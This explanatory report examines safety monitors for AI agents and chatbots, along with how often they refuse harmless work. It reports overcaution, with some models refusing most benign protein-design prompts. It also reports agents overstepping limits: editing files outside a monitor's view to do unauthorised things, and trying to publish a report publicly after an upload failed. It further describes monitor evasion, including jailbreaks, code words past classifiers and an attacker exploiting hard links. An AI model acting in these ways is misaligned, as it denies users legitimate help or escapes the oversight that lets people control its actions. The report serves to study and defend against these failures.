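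The core of Agenra's monitor is written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. The proofs show, among other things, that the core never exceeds a finite usage limit and correctly tests an argument's declared origin. They do not cover the Python software that translates the rules and passes on the calls. Users must also trust that the directory is correct and that the function removes everything confidential.

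### Rules for what commands do

Rules about tool calls work poorly for a shell, where one tool can run any program. Tether and AgentBouncer, both from November 2026, check the effects of a command instead.

Tether runs each command in a temporary layer over the file system, so that changes stay separate from the real files. It records the command's system calls (its requests to the operating system) and holds outgoing network requests at a proxy. It uses these records to infer a series of simple actions, such as copying or uploading a file. If the rules permit every action, Tether applies the changes to the real files and releases the network requests. Otherwise it discards both.

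Tether also labels files by how sensitive they are. Sistla and colleagues describe an agent that uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory over it and then repeats the upload command. Tether allows the first upload and blocks the second, because the copy gave the report the inventory's label. A monitor that judged each command only by its wording would treat both uploads alike.

The part of Tether that applies the rules is written in Lean. For the rules used in their tests, Sistla and colleagues proved seven properties, including that secret data never reaches an outside computer. Each proof has the form

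for every finite sequence of actions a, not bad(exec(S₀, a)),

where exec(S₀, a) is the state that results when the monitor applies the rules to a from the starting state S₀. The proofs leave out the software that turns system calls into simple actions. When an AI attacker tried to get past an early version, it succeeded 40 per cent of the time, partly because Tether failed to track hard links, which give one file several names. After three rounds of repairs the rate was zero. Users also have to trust the operating system, the network proxy and the Lean software itself.

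AgentBouncer intercepts system calls before they take effect and uses a language model to decide the difficult cases. An attack-free task led to 28,167 decisions on average. A list of 60 fixed rules settled almost 97 per cent of them, and stored verdicts settled nearly all the rest. About eight per task reached the model, which checks whether a request is safe and whether the task needs it. For example, the model can permit a change to the shell's startup file if the user asked for one, but refuse it if the user only wanted help with documentation.

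Nobody has proved anything about these verdicts, so users have to trust the model, the fixed rules, the operating system and the company that runs the model. Storing verdicts adds another risk. In one case, the model allowed a harmless request to read a system file and extended the permission to the whole folder, which later let an attack read another file there.

### Security and completed work

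Each team tested its own system on different tasks, so the results below do not rank the systems.

| System | Test | Attack success without monitor | Attack success with monitor | Legitimate work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | AgentDojo | 39.9% | 1.0% | Completion maintained |
| Progent | ASB, another agent security benchmark | 70.3% | 3.9% | Completion maintained |
| Agenra | Report task, Qwen model | 15 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 5 of 5 attack-free tasks completed, with or without monitor |
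| Agenra | Report task, Hermes model | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 5 of 5 attack-free tasks completed, with or without monitor |
| Tether | 344 recorded attacks | Not measured | 0% | Blocks in 4.7% of 1,590 harmless recordings |
| AgentBouncer | 340 attacks on coding agents | 99.41% | 10.59% | Attack-free tasks completed: 71.47% without monitor, 72.94% with |

The monitors don't seem to reduce completed work by much, but some of the tests were narrow. Agenra's trials used a simple task and a version of the rules that did not yet require the text to come from the right function. During attacks, Qwen finished only 5 of 20 tasks and Hermes 10 of 20, whether or not a monitor was running, so blocking the forbidden message did not help the agents finish more tasks. Further trials with Claude models on GitHub tasks showed no security benefit, because none of those attacks succeeded even without a monitor.

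Tether's perfect score covers only recordings in which it could trace every action. Of the remaining recordings, 28.2 per cent in one benchmark and 22.1 per cent in the other required a judgement about content that no set of formal rules could make. In many others the agent used databases or background processes, which Tether could not analyse, so it could only block them or ask the user. Sistla and colleagues also used recordings from the benchmarks to refine their rules, so the result may not carry over to new tasks. Because the agent in a recording cannot respond to a block, the test does not measure how many tasks it would have finished.

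On the same recordings, auto mode caught 91.6 per cent of attacks and wrongly blocked 9.7 per cent of harmless runs. When Sistla and colleagues gave it Tether's rules in writing, it wrongly blocked 3.5 per cent of harmless runs, fewer than Tether did, but missed 37 of the 344 attacks. For actions that exact rules can describe, software that applies the rules mechanically is more dependable than a language model that reads them.

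Fixed rules alone can block too much open-ended work. When Joos and Pradel removed the language model from AgentBouncer and refused everything the fixed rules did not allow, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 8.24 per cent of its tasks. It could not save changes to the code it was supposed to repair. Broader fixed rules would have allowed more work and probably more attacks.

### A correct monitor with the wrong rules

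A proof that a monitor follows its rules does not show that the rules are the right ones. After the trials with the confidential report, Shivakumar and colleagues replayed the agents' calls and found that the original rules admitted five messages whose text had not come from the function that selects public fields. The monitor allowed them because the text carried a public label and Alice was the right recipient. A new rule about the text's origin stopped all five. That rule still accepts material from an attacker if the agent passes it through the function first, and closing this gap takes another rule.

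Some mistakes break no rule. Arunkumar and colleagues consider an agent that schedules repairs for industrial machines. It might order a repair because of an estimate that a healthy machine has only three operating cycles left. The order is wrong even if the agent used a permitted tool and data from a permitted source. ConfGuard therefore compares such estimates with the machine's earlier readings, since its remaining life should not drop suddenly. Similarly, a coding agent can put a harmful change into a file it has permission to edit, and Tether's rules would not detect it.

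Writing good rules takes time. Sistla and colleagues note that practical rules for SELinux, a system that restricts what programs on Linux may do, took about five years to develop. A proof can show that a long set of rules has a certain property, but someone first has to think of the property. Verification also does not remove the limit that Schneider proved, so even a perfect veto cannot make an agent finish its work.

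### One component for every task

Complete mediation means that no action can take effect without the monitor's approval. If the monitor wrongly blocks a common command or stops responding, it can hold up every task that depends on it. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least common mechanism recommends against this kind of dependence by minimising the machinery that all users share. But a reference monitor has to be shared, because any route around it would also be open to an attacker.

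Protecting a monitor against tampering can make its faults harder to fix. An engineer has to change the monitor's rules or code to correct it, and the protection prevents agents from making such changes. If the engineer works through an agent whose commands the monitor checks, the monitor may block the repair.

Defenders of reference monitors can reply that a tamper-proof monitor can still be changed, provided that the design restricts who can change it and by what route. Anderson expected permissions to change often and placed the programs for changing them inside the protected part of the system. In Agenra, the application that installs the rules can revise them, but the agent cannot. An engineer could have separate access that does not pass through any agent.

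An authorised change can still make a monitor block something it used to allow, even when the change only adds permissions. Shivakumar and colleagues describe an agent with two single-use permissions, the first to delete file B and the second to delete file A, which the monitor tries in that order. The agent can delete A and then B. If an engineer widens the first permission to cover either file, deleting A uses up that permission. The remaining one covers only A, so the monitor blocks the deletion of B. The change also lets the agent delete A twice.

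Agenra can check a revision before it takes effect. If Adm(P) is the set of action sequences that the old rules P admit, the check tries to prove that

Adm(P) ⊆ Adm(P′)

for the new rules P′, so that everything the agent could do before remains possible. Shivakumar and colleagues wrote 51 revisions to test it. The check approved all 21 that preserved existing work and none of the 30 that did not. It does not establish that a revision is safe. Raising the limit on messages to Alice from one to two passes, because the old sequences all still work, but the agent can now send a second message.

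The people who maintain a monitor could also compromise it. Anderson warned that someone working on a system could leave a trap door, a hidden way to suspend its controls, and wanted only security-cleared staff to build the critical parts.

Maintenance is harder still when the monitor is a language model. Sistla and colleagues argue that a successful attack on a formal monitor reveals a specific fault that engineers can fix permanently, whereas a language model with a reworded prompt may fail again on similar input. Engineers can rerun old cases to look for new wrong blocks, but they have no proof like Agenra's that the monitor will still allow all the work it used to allow.

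## How often do AI systems refuse harmless requests, and who bears the cost?

The second premise of the low-risk argument is that wrong blocks do little harm. Current AI systems refuse few harmless requests across all their traffic, but these refusals mainly affect people whose work resembles something dangerous, such as biologists and security researchers. In one test, some systems refused most of the harmless requests.

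### How researchers measure over-refusal

Researchers measure over-refusal by collecting harmless requests that look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. They send these to a model, have people or another model judge each reply, and report the share of refusals.

Paul Röttger and colleagues built XSTest, the first benchmark for refusals of harmless requests. As Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) recount in *RefusalBench*, its 250 handwritten prompts showed that models refuse plainly safe requests worded like unsafe ones. OR-Bench later extended the idea to 80,000 prompts and 32 models. Models with stronger safety training tended to refuse more of the harmless prompts too.

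AI companies now run similar tests before releasing a model. In August 2025, Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* put the over-refusal rate of Claude Opus 4.1 at 0.08 per cent. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a commentary on a later card, gives 0.23 per cent for Opus 4.5 and 0.13 per cent for Opus 4.1. The two figures for Opus 4.1 differ, presumably because Anthropic changed the test, so rates from different cards are hard to compare. In July 2026, Anthropic described the rate for Claude Opus 5 as among the lowest of any recent model.

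Such results can leave out the effect of the filters around a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two versions of one model. Fable, the version for the general public, has stricter classifiers, programs that sort text into categories such as harmful and harmless. Anthropic tested Mythos and found that it rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics. But according to the card, Fable's classifiers will "continue to block some benign or borderline uses".

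The card also defines false positives as uses that the classifier "is not intended to block". If Anthropic deliberately blocks a harmless request to keep a wide safety margin, the block does not count as an error, even though the person who sent the request gets no answer.

### The same task with three proteins

In May 2026, Weidener and colleagues at the company Applied Scientific Intelligence tested 19 models on protein design. Their 141 prompts form 47 groups of three, and only the target protein changes within each group. One group asks for a method of designing a protein that binds tightly to a target. The target is the human protein EGFR in the benign version and a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium in the borderline version. In the dual-use version (one that could serve both peaceful and harmful ends), it is a bacterial toxin that US authorities regulate as a serious threat.

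Weidener and colleagues gave each model each prompt five times and had a panel of judge models from other companies classify the replies. They counted a reply as a strict refusal if it declined the task or deflected to a different one. By this measure, the 19 models refused 30.2 per cent of the time. In the original run of 18 models, the rate was 20.0 per cent for benign prompts, 33.6 per cent for borderline prompts and 41.8 per cent for dual-use prompts.

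Individual models varied widely around these averages. Thirteen models refused at most 6 per cent of benign prompts, and three older Claude models refused about a third. Three models refused more than half: GPT-5.5 (57.9 per cent), Claude Opus 4.7 (76.6 per cent) and Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI (91.5 per cent).

Claude's refusals probably came largely from a filter outside the model. Weidener and colleagues also sent 15 clearly harmful prompts, and every Claude refusal was a block by a content filter. In the main test, the judges classified 99.8 per cent of Claude's refusals as citing safety policy, which suggests that the refusals were a few standard messages rather than separate judgements. The results therefore describe Anthropic's whole service, including any part that acts as a veto-only monitor.

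The Claude models refused 10.1 per cent of benign prompts about predicting a protein's structure, but 83.6 per cent of those about designing enzymes. Explaining the purpose of the work made little difference. In a smaller test, both Claude models refused every borderline and dual-use prompt, even when their instructions said that the user was an accredited researcher doing approved work.

A scientist who gets a refusal can turn to another model, but an automated pipeline may stop. Weidener and colleagues mention a separate benchmark, ABLE, on which three of six leading models refused every protein-design task. A refusal rate alone doesn't show how such blocks add up over a long task.

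### Why refusal rates misrank models

A refusal rate does not show whether a model refuses the right requests, so Weidener and colleagues also calculated Youden's J, a measure of how well a test separates two groups:

J = share of dual-use prompts refused − share of benign prompts refused.

J is 1 for a model that refuses every dual-use prompt and no benign ones, and 0 for a model that refuses both equally often. The table gives refusal rates for seven models and a second version of J that replaces the dual-use prompts with the 15 clearly harmful ones.

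| Model | All main prompts | Benign | Dual-use | Clearly harmful | J, dual-use | J, clearly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100% | 0.038 | 0.085 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100% | 100% | 0.234 | 0.234 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.0% | 33.3% | 100% | 100% | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.8% | 57.9% | 87.7% | 100% | 0.298 | 0.421 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% | 0.787 | 0.970 |
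| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 7.8% | 3.8% | 17.0% | 96.0% | 0.132 | 0.922 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 0.004 | 0.013 |

Kimi K2.6 refused more than any other model but hardly distinguished between benign and dual-use prompts. xAI's Grok 4.20 ranked seventh by overall refusals and first by J. The overall refusal rate rose from 75.0 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 to 90.9 per cent for Opus 4.7. Opus 4.6 had already refused every dual-use prompt, so the increase added no protection on those prompts. Of the 23 prompts that only Opus 4.7 usually refused, 21 were benign.

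J has a weakness too, because it rewards models for refusing dual-use prompts, although these describe legitimate research. A protein that binds to a toxin, for example, might help to detect or neutralise it. Gemini scores poorly on the first version of J because it gave at least partial help with most dual-use prompts. On the second version, it scores close to Grok because it refused nearly all clearly harmful prompts. Which model is better therefore depends on how much dual-use research models should support. Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6 score poorly on both versions because they refused so many benign prompts.

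### Filters for security work

In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders often do the same things. A company may hire people to break into its own network, and researchers take malicious software apart to learn how to stop it. A filter that checks only the request may not be able to distinguish a defender from an attacker.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a two-stage monitor. A fast classifier picks out text about cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model rates how dangerous it is. OpenAI sends some of the high-risk traffic to a less capable model, so a wrongly flagged user may get a weaker answer instead of no answer.

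OpenAI tested the second stage on difficult examples that security experts had labelled. It caught 77.8 per cent of the dangerous prompts and 88.8 per cent of the dangerous replies, but only 37.1 per cent of the prompts and 24.1 per cent of the replies it flagged were actually dangerous. These figures do not carry over to ordinary traffic. Dangerous requests are rarer there, which raises the share of mistaken flags, but borderline cases are also rarer, which lowers it. OpenAI acknowledges that the monitor will sometimes prevent low-risk use, because the company chose to catch as many dangerous exchanges as possible.

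In *Cyber Safety*, OpenAI expects a "very small portion" of traffic to go to a weaker model, GPT-5.2, and warns that this can happen to developers whose work only resembles security research. Affected users could regain full access by verifying their identity, and OpenAI planned to check individual requests instead of restricting accounts in most cases.

A later OpenAI help page about GPT-5.6 still describes checks on whole accounts. After many requests that look risky, the system may run extra checks on everything the account sends, including requests on unrelated subjects. These checks can delay answers. Users can report a mistake, but the report does not immediately end the checks.

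False positives also create more work for reviewers and can delay the detection of malicious users, according to OpenAI's system card. A needless flag can therefore reduce safety even when the person who triggered it hardly notices.

Skilled attackers may find the filter less of an obstacle than honest professionals do, because a defender who follows the rules will not try to evade it. OpenAI's testers spent 1,375 hours looking for jailbreaks, ways of phrasing requests that get around safeguards, and found six that worked on all six test requests. The UK AI Security Institute developed a broadly effective jailbreak in about ten hours, though using it required retries.

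Anthropic found a similar tradeoff in June 2026. In Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also refused more harmless ones. Neither company's figures measure how much defensive work was lost, for example, how many security flaws stayed open longer because a filter stopped someone from studying them.

### What users report

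User complaints include examples of wrongly blocked requests but don't show how often such blocks occur. SC Media's *Anthropic's Opus 4.7 safeguards hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* summarises coverage by The Register of more than 30 complaints about Claude Code in April 2026. Users posted them on GitHub, where programmers share code, and reported blocks on ordinary programming, structural biology and teaching material about cybersecurity. *Claude opus 4.7* (2026), a post on the forum of the code editor Cursor, describes a blocked request to change a setting from true to false.

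It is hard to tell from thirty complaints how common such blocks are without knowing how many requests went through, and people rarely post about requests that worked. The biology complaints are more credible because RefusalBench measured many wrong refusals in the same model a month later. The programming complaints have no comparable support, and a software fault could have caused some of them.

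Journalists ran into the same problem with Claude Fable 5. Silicon Canals reports that The Verge and Business Insider triggered the model's biology filter with questions that had no plausible connection to weapons. The service passed flagged questions to an older model and notified the user.

Users cannot report a restriction they don't know about, and may instead blame a poor answer on the model or on their question. Fable 5 originally had a hidden safeguard that made its help with developing advanced language models less effective. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reports that Anthropic apologised after an outcry in June 2026 and said it would make the safeguard visible.

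### How Anthropic reduced refusals

Anthropic's research on filters found much lower refusal rates than RefusalBench did. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced two classifiers, one for the user's prompt and one for the model's reply. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples based on a constitution, a written description of what to allow and what to block. On 5,000 randomly chosen conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. They also increased the amount of computation by 23.7 per cent.

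In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reduced the refusal rate to 0.05 per cent of production traffic. In the older design, attackers could tell the model to use code words, such as "food flavorings" for dangerous chemicals, so that the reply looked harmless by itself. The new exchange classifier reads the reply together with the prompt. It let through less than half as many serious attacks per attempt, but cost about 50 per cent more to run.

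To save money, Cunningham and colleagues then split the work into two stages, as in Claude Code's monitor. A cheaper classifier checked every exchange and passed about one in ten to a more accurate classifier, and only the second classifier could refuse.

The final design replaces the first classifier with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the language model computes anyway as it writes. For each token t, the probe gives a score z(t), and a higher score means that harm is more likely. A single misleading token could produce a high score and condemn a harmless reply, so training uses the average over the last M tokens:

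average score at t = [z(t) + z(t−1) + … + z(t−M+1)] / M.

If M is 10, and nine tokens score −4 while one scores +6, the average is −3, so the one high score does not make the passage look harmful. The second stage combines a probe with a separate classifier because the two pick up different signs of harm. The whole system uses about one-fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier alone. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks, no tester found a single method that drew out answers to all eight forbidden questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give.

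The 0.05 per cent includes justified refusals, so the share of harmless exchanges that the system stops should be lower. However, the figure covers only a filter for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. At 100 million exchanges a day, that rate would mean 50,000 refusals a day.

A low average refusal rate is also compatible with the high rates in RefusalBench. If one exchange in 10,000 concerns protein design and a filter blocks three-quarters of those, the overall refusal rate rises by only 0.0075 percentage points, but protein designers have most of their requests refused. A company that looks only at the average could conclude that its filter does almost no harm.

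### How much protection does a monitor add?

A monitor that often blocks harmless requests might be acceptable if it prevented enough harm. However, models already refuse many harmful requests, and a monitor adds no protection by blocking those too. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) therefore measured how well monitors catch the harmful requests that a model would answer.

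Karne wrote indirect, direct and blunt versions of 647 harmful requests and gave each version to Google's open model Gemma 4 eight times. The model answered 12 of the blunt requests at least once, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones. It refused 344 requests when the wording was blunt but answered them when it was softer. For 297 of these, two automatic graders both found at least one harmful answer.

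Karne set each monitor to flag 1 per cent of harmless conversations. The results below are for the indirect requests.

| Monitor | Caught among 307 requests the model refused | Caught among 340 requests the model answered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% |

Llama Guard 3 caught about 80 requests that the model would have refused anyway, and only about 14 that the model would have answered. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard caught about 187 that the model would have answered. Both monitors wrongly flagged the same share of harmless conversations, but gpt-oss-safeguard added about thirteen times as much protection.

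Combining monitors did not help. The best single monitor missed 153 of the 344 requests that the model answered only when they were worded more softly. The seven monitors Karne tested missed 184 when combined under the same 1 per cent limit on false positives. Sharing that limit made each monitor less sensitive, and they tended to miss the same requests. Even when Karne allowed the text monitors a false-positive rate of 10 per cent, they missed more than a third of the requests.

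This seems to happen because models and monitors both treat blunt wording as a sign of harm. Karne trained Qwen3Guard on harmful requests in all three wordings, which raised the share of answered requests it caught from 24 to 98 per cent but also produced more false positives. Adding harmless requests in several wordings reduced these errors, and the monitor still caught 89 per cent. Training on harmless prompts from an over-refusal benchmark worked less well, because the monitor learned to discount indirect wording and lost its gains on other tests. Training a monitor to score better on over-refusal can therefore make it miss more harm.

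All these monitors checked the request before the model answered. Cunningham and colleagues' classifier also checks the reply, where harm may be easier to recognise, so Karne's results may understate what such a classifier adds.

### Partial answers instead of refusals

OpenAI researchers proposed safe completions in 2025 as an alternative to all-or-nothing refusal. A safe completion addresses what the user needs without giving harmful details (Li, Wang and colleagues, *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, 2026). OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex to answer low-risk security requests in full and to give the most helpful safe answer it can to high-risk ones. Someone who asks for a working attack on a software flaw might get an explanation of the flaw and advice on fixing it.

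For a wrongly suspected user, a partial answer is probably better than none. Li and colleagues cite earlier research in which people rated unexplained refusals worse than safe general information. In their own test of 16 models on harmful prompts, most models gave ethical reasons for refusing, which puts the blame on the user. If a harmless request gets the same response, the user gets no answer and is also accused of wrongdoing.

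Partial answers make over-refusal harder to measure. A test that counts only refusals may record a success even if the reply leaves out the step the user needed. Partial answers can also reveal too much. In RefusalBench, nine of 18 models refused fewer than half of the dual-use prompts but gave partial help with at least a tenth of them. Weidener and colleagues did not establish how dangerous this help was, and noted that a partial answer could be anything from harmless advice to a full protocol with a disclaimer.

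A veto-only monitor cannot write a safe completion itself. When it rejects a reply, the user gets a useful partial answer only if the model can produce one that the monitor accepts.

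## What happens when a monitor checks every action of a long task?

An agent may issue hundreds of commands to carry out a single request, so a monitor that checks each of them has hundreds of chances to be wrong, compared with one when a chatbot answers a single question. In auto mode, the Claude Code setting in which Anthropic's monitor reviews actions in place of the user, the monitor blocks about one harmless action in 250. At that rate, the chance of at least one wrong block over 200 checked actions is about 55 per cent. The agent usually finds another way and loses little time, but some people switch off a check that interrupts them too often.

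### Which actions reach the monitor

As Anthropic described it on 25 March 2026, auto mode sorts actions into three tiers. The first covers actions that cannot change anything, such as reading files and searching code, and anything the user's rules permit. The second covers edits to files inside the project folder, which programmers can inspect and undo later. Actions in these two tiers run without review. The monitor checks everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

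Some users have rules that allow every Python command, and a Python program can do almost anything. Auto mode suspends broad rules like this because they would let the commands that could do the most damage bypass the monitor. Narrow rules, such as permission to run one particular test, still apply.

Anthropic withholds the output of the agent's tools from the monitor, as well as the agent's explanations, because attackers are most likely to plant instructions in tool output. If a file tells the agent to send the project's passwords to a web address and the agent tries to do so, the monitor can reject the upload without having read the file, because the user never asked for the upload. However, the monitor cannot check where a name came from. If the agent cancels job "abc123", the monitor cannot tell whether the agent looked the name up or made it up.

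Anthropic also tried giving the monitor other inputs. Adding the agent's messages and the tool outputs made the monitor worse at catching overeager actions, in which the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. The monitor missed the fewest dangers when the user's messages were removed, but it then blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

Later versions give the monitor a little more context. According to Anthropic's current documentation, it also receives the project's standing instructions and, before a command that could discard unsaved code changes, a report on whether there are any.

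### Error rates of the two stages

Anthropic tested the monitor's fast first stage, alone and together with the slower second stage, on real commands from its employees and on artificial attempts to leak data.

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real calls) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed (52 real overeager actions) | 6.6% | 17% |
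| Dangerous actions missed (1,000 synthetic data leaks) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage cancels about 95 per cent of the first stage's false alarms, but it also lets through about one in nine of the overeager actions the first stage caught. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to the code) has not agreed to a force-push, which overwrites a branch's history on the server.

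The 17 per cent is based on only 52 actions, so by a standard calculation the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. The false-positive rate is based on far more data, but all of it comes from one company's staff, and the monitor may make more mistakes on projects unlike theirs.

### How wrong blocks add up

If a monitor wrongly blocks a harmless action with probability p, it allows the action with probability 1 − p. If its mistakes are independent of one another, it allows all of k harmless actions with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one wrong block is therefore

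1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a monitor wrongly blocks each action independently with probability p = 0.004, the chance of at least one wrong block in a task of k = 200 actions is 1 − 0.996^200, or about 55 per cent. The average number of wrong blocks is kp = 0.8. The same calculation applies when several monitors each check one action.

Here k counts only the actions that reach the monitor, and most sessions have far fewer than 200 of these. *AgentLogs* (2026), a dataset of 28.5 million tool calls, mostly by GitHub's Copilot agent, has an average of 45.6 calls per session. About 37 per cent of the calls, or 17 per session, involve the shell. An average session probably has between 17 and 46 checked actions.

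| Checked actions | Chance of a wrong block, both stages | Chance of a wrong block, first stage alone |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 7% | 78% |
| 46 | 17% | 98% |
| 200 | 55% | Over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 98% | Over 99.9% |

The second stage mainly limits wrong blocks to long jobs, such as an agent's overnight run. Without it, the monitor would wrongly block at least one action in most ordinary sessions.

Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that about 10 per cent of session transcripts at the software company Gusto included a block. This roughly fits the numbers above, but the comparison is imprecise because the figure includes correct blocks and Gusto's sessions may be longer or shorter than those in *AgentLogs*.

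### When mistakes cluster

The formula assumes that every check has the same error rate and that one mistake does not make the next more likely. Suppose instead that one session in ten involves a company server that the monitor does not recognise. In those sessions it wrongly blocks 4 per cent of harmless actions, and in the rest it blocks none. The average error rate is still 0.4 per cent, so a session of 200 actions still has 0.8 wrong blocks on average. But only about 10 per cent of sessions have any wrong blocks, and those have about eight each.

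Real mistakes seem to cluster. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, such as cancelling a user's old jobs on a shared computer cluster. Among harmless actions that would have changed something, auto mode blocked 9.2 per cent in low-risk settings and 34.8 per cent in high-risk ones, such as systems that serve customers. Of the 22 wrong blocks, 13 came from requests to restart services, partly because the agent retried blocked commands and the monitor blocked them again. Anthropic's documentation attributes repeated blocks to missing context about a company's systems.

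Other mistakes are closer to chance. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak describe testing the code editor Cursor's monitor on the same case several times. If it allowed the case six times and blocked it four, they usually found that its instructions were too vague. When a monitor is this inconsistent, retrying a blocked action often gets it allowed, whether the action is harmful or harmless.

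### How many blocks are correct?

Anthropic has not published how often Claude Code's agents propose dangerous actions, so any estimate of how many blocks are correct needs an assumption. Let d be the share of actions that are dangerous, m the share of dangerous actions that the monitor misses, and p its false-positive rate. Then

share of blocks that are correct = d(1 − m) / [d(1 − m) + (1 − d)p].

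Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous. In 100,000 actions, the monitor blocks 83 of the 100 dangerous ones and about 400 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so about 17 per cent of its blocks are correct. The first stage alone would block 93 dangerous actions and almost 8,500 harmless ones, and only about 1 per cent of its blocks would be correct.

The result depends heavily on d, the share of actions that are dangerous. About 2 per cent of the full monitor's blocks would be correct if one action in 10,000 were dangerous, and about half would be correct if one in 210 were. A user who finds that five out of six blocks are mistakes may think the monitor is broken, even though it has stopped 83 of 100 dangerous actions.

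Mistaken blocks can also be hard to identify. When Trębacz and colleagues tested OpenAI's monitor for Codex on actions that users had approved, it rejected 0.9 per cent of them. Users approve nearly everything, so some of those rejections may have been right.

### What happens after a block

A wrong block in Claude Code usually does little harm because the agent can keep working. The agent receives a reason, which in most sessions is just the name of a rule, such as "Data Exfiltration", and an instruction to find a safer path without trying to get around the block. If the monitor blocks a package installation, for instance, the agent may be able to use a package the project already includes.

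Trębacz and colleagues give a snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no review. The monitor checked the other 720 and denied seven. In four of those cases Codex found a safer way to continue, and in three it stopped and asked the user. If people had approved actions by hand, they would have been interrupted 720 times. At Cursor, the monitor blocks around 4 per cent of the actions it reviews, but only about 7 per cent of chats have any interruption.

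When the agent cannot find another way, control returns to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If wrong blocks were independent, three in a row would occur in about one in 80,000 sessions of 200 checks. But if a wrongly blocked action had a 50% chance of being blocked again at each retry, a quarter of wrong blocks would lead to three in a row. So the rule mainly matters when the monitor repeats the same mistake.

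The limit also reduces the number of times an agent can attempt something harmful. If the monitor had an independent 17 per cent chance of missing each dangerous action, an agent would have a 43 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts and a 98 per cent chance in 20. Real verdicts on similar commands are unlikely to be independent, so these figures probably overstate the risk from simple repetition. Codex is stricter about blocks that are spread out. OpenAI says it interrupts the agent after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews.

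In the March version of auto mode, an unattended session ended when it reached Anthropic's limit. Under the rule now in Anthropic's documentation, the blocked action does not run but the agent carries on. Ending the session could leave a job half done because of a few wrong blocks. Letting it continue avoids this but gives an agent that keeps proposing dangerous actions more chances to get one past the monitor.

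When one way of doing a task fails, an agent may try a riskier one. In an incident inside Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the publication. The monitor didn't cause the upload to fail, but a wrong block could push an agent toward a worse alternative in the same way.

The alternative may also avoid the monitor. In the tests by Ji and colleagues, agents that could not find the usual command often edited the files that listed jobs or stored objects. These files were in the project folder, so the monitor did not check the edits. The edits made up 93 of the 253 actions that changed something, and 51 of the 93 affected things the user had not authorised.

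### Tests on harder tasks

The monitor made many more mistakes in outside tests than on Anthropic's own traffic. In a test by Ji and colleagues, it checked 160 actions, blocking 31.9 per cent of the harmless ones and missing 70.3 per cent of the dangerous ones. When edits it did not check are included, 81 per cent of dangerous actions went through. Auto mode raised the share of tasks the agent completed safely only from 29.7 to 32.8 per cent.

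Ji and colleagues caution against comparing these rates with Anthropic's. They wrote requests in which authorised and forbidden targets had almost the same name, whereas most real commands are not borderline. They also ran each request only once. Still, the tests show how much the 55 per cent figure depends on the kind of work being checked. At a false-positive rate of 31.9 per cent, the chance of at least one wrong block reaches 85 per cent after five checked actions.

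In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a different problem, harm hidden inside a program that the user has asked the agent to run. They built 102 such tasks and paired each with a harmless version that had the same request and command. With auto mode, 62.7 per cent of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm, compared with 71.6 per cent when nothing checked the commands. Auto mode also blocked the necessary command in 3.9 per cent of the harmless versions. On a broader set of 682 tasks, the rate of harm fell from 19.7 to 14.8 per cent.

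Wu and colleagues used an OpenAI model as the monitor and a Chinese model as the agent, so their results are better evidence about auto mode's design than about its usual performance. The runs without checks also used different agent software, which may explain part of the gap.

Like Tether, Wu and colleagues' system, Caper, first runs each command in an isolated copy and discards the changes if the command is blocked. Unlike Tether, it gives a language model a short report of what changed and lets it decide whether to block. Harm fell to 7.8 per cent of the dangerous tasks, and the monitor blocked one of the 102 harmless twins. When the same model received the conversation but no report, it blocked 61.8 per cent of the twins. Over a long task, this difference would grow with every check. Caper cannot undo effects outside the copy, so Wu and colleagues cut off network access.

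### Auto mode compared with human approval

Before auto mode, Claude Code asked the user to approve most commands, so the monitor's mistakes have to be compared with those of a tired human. In August 2026, Anthropic published a study of 1,053 professional testers it had hired through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in a test environment. Once per session, the text of one approval request changed to show a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, but the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

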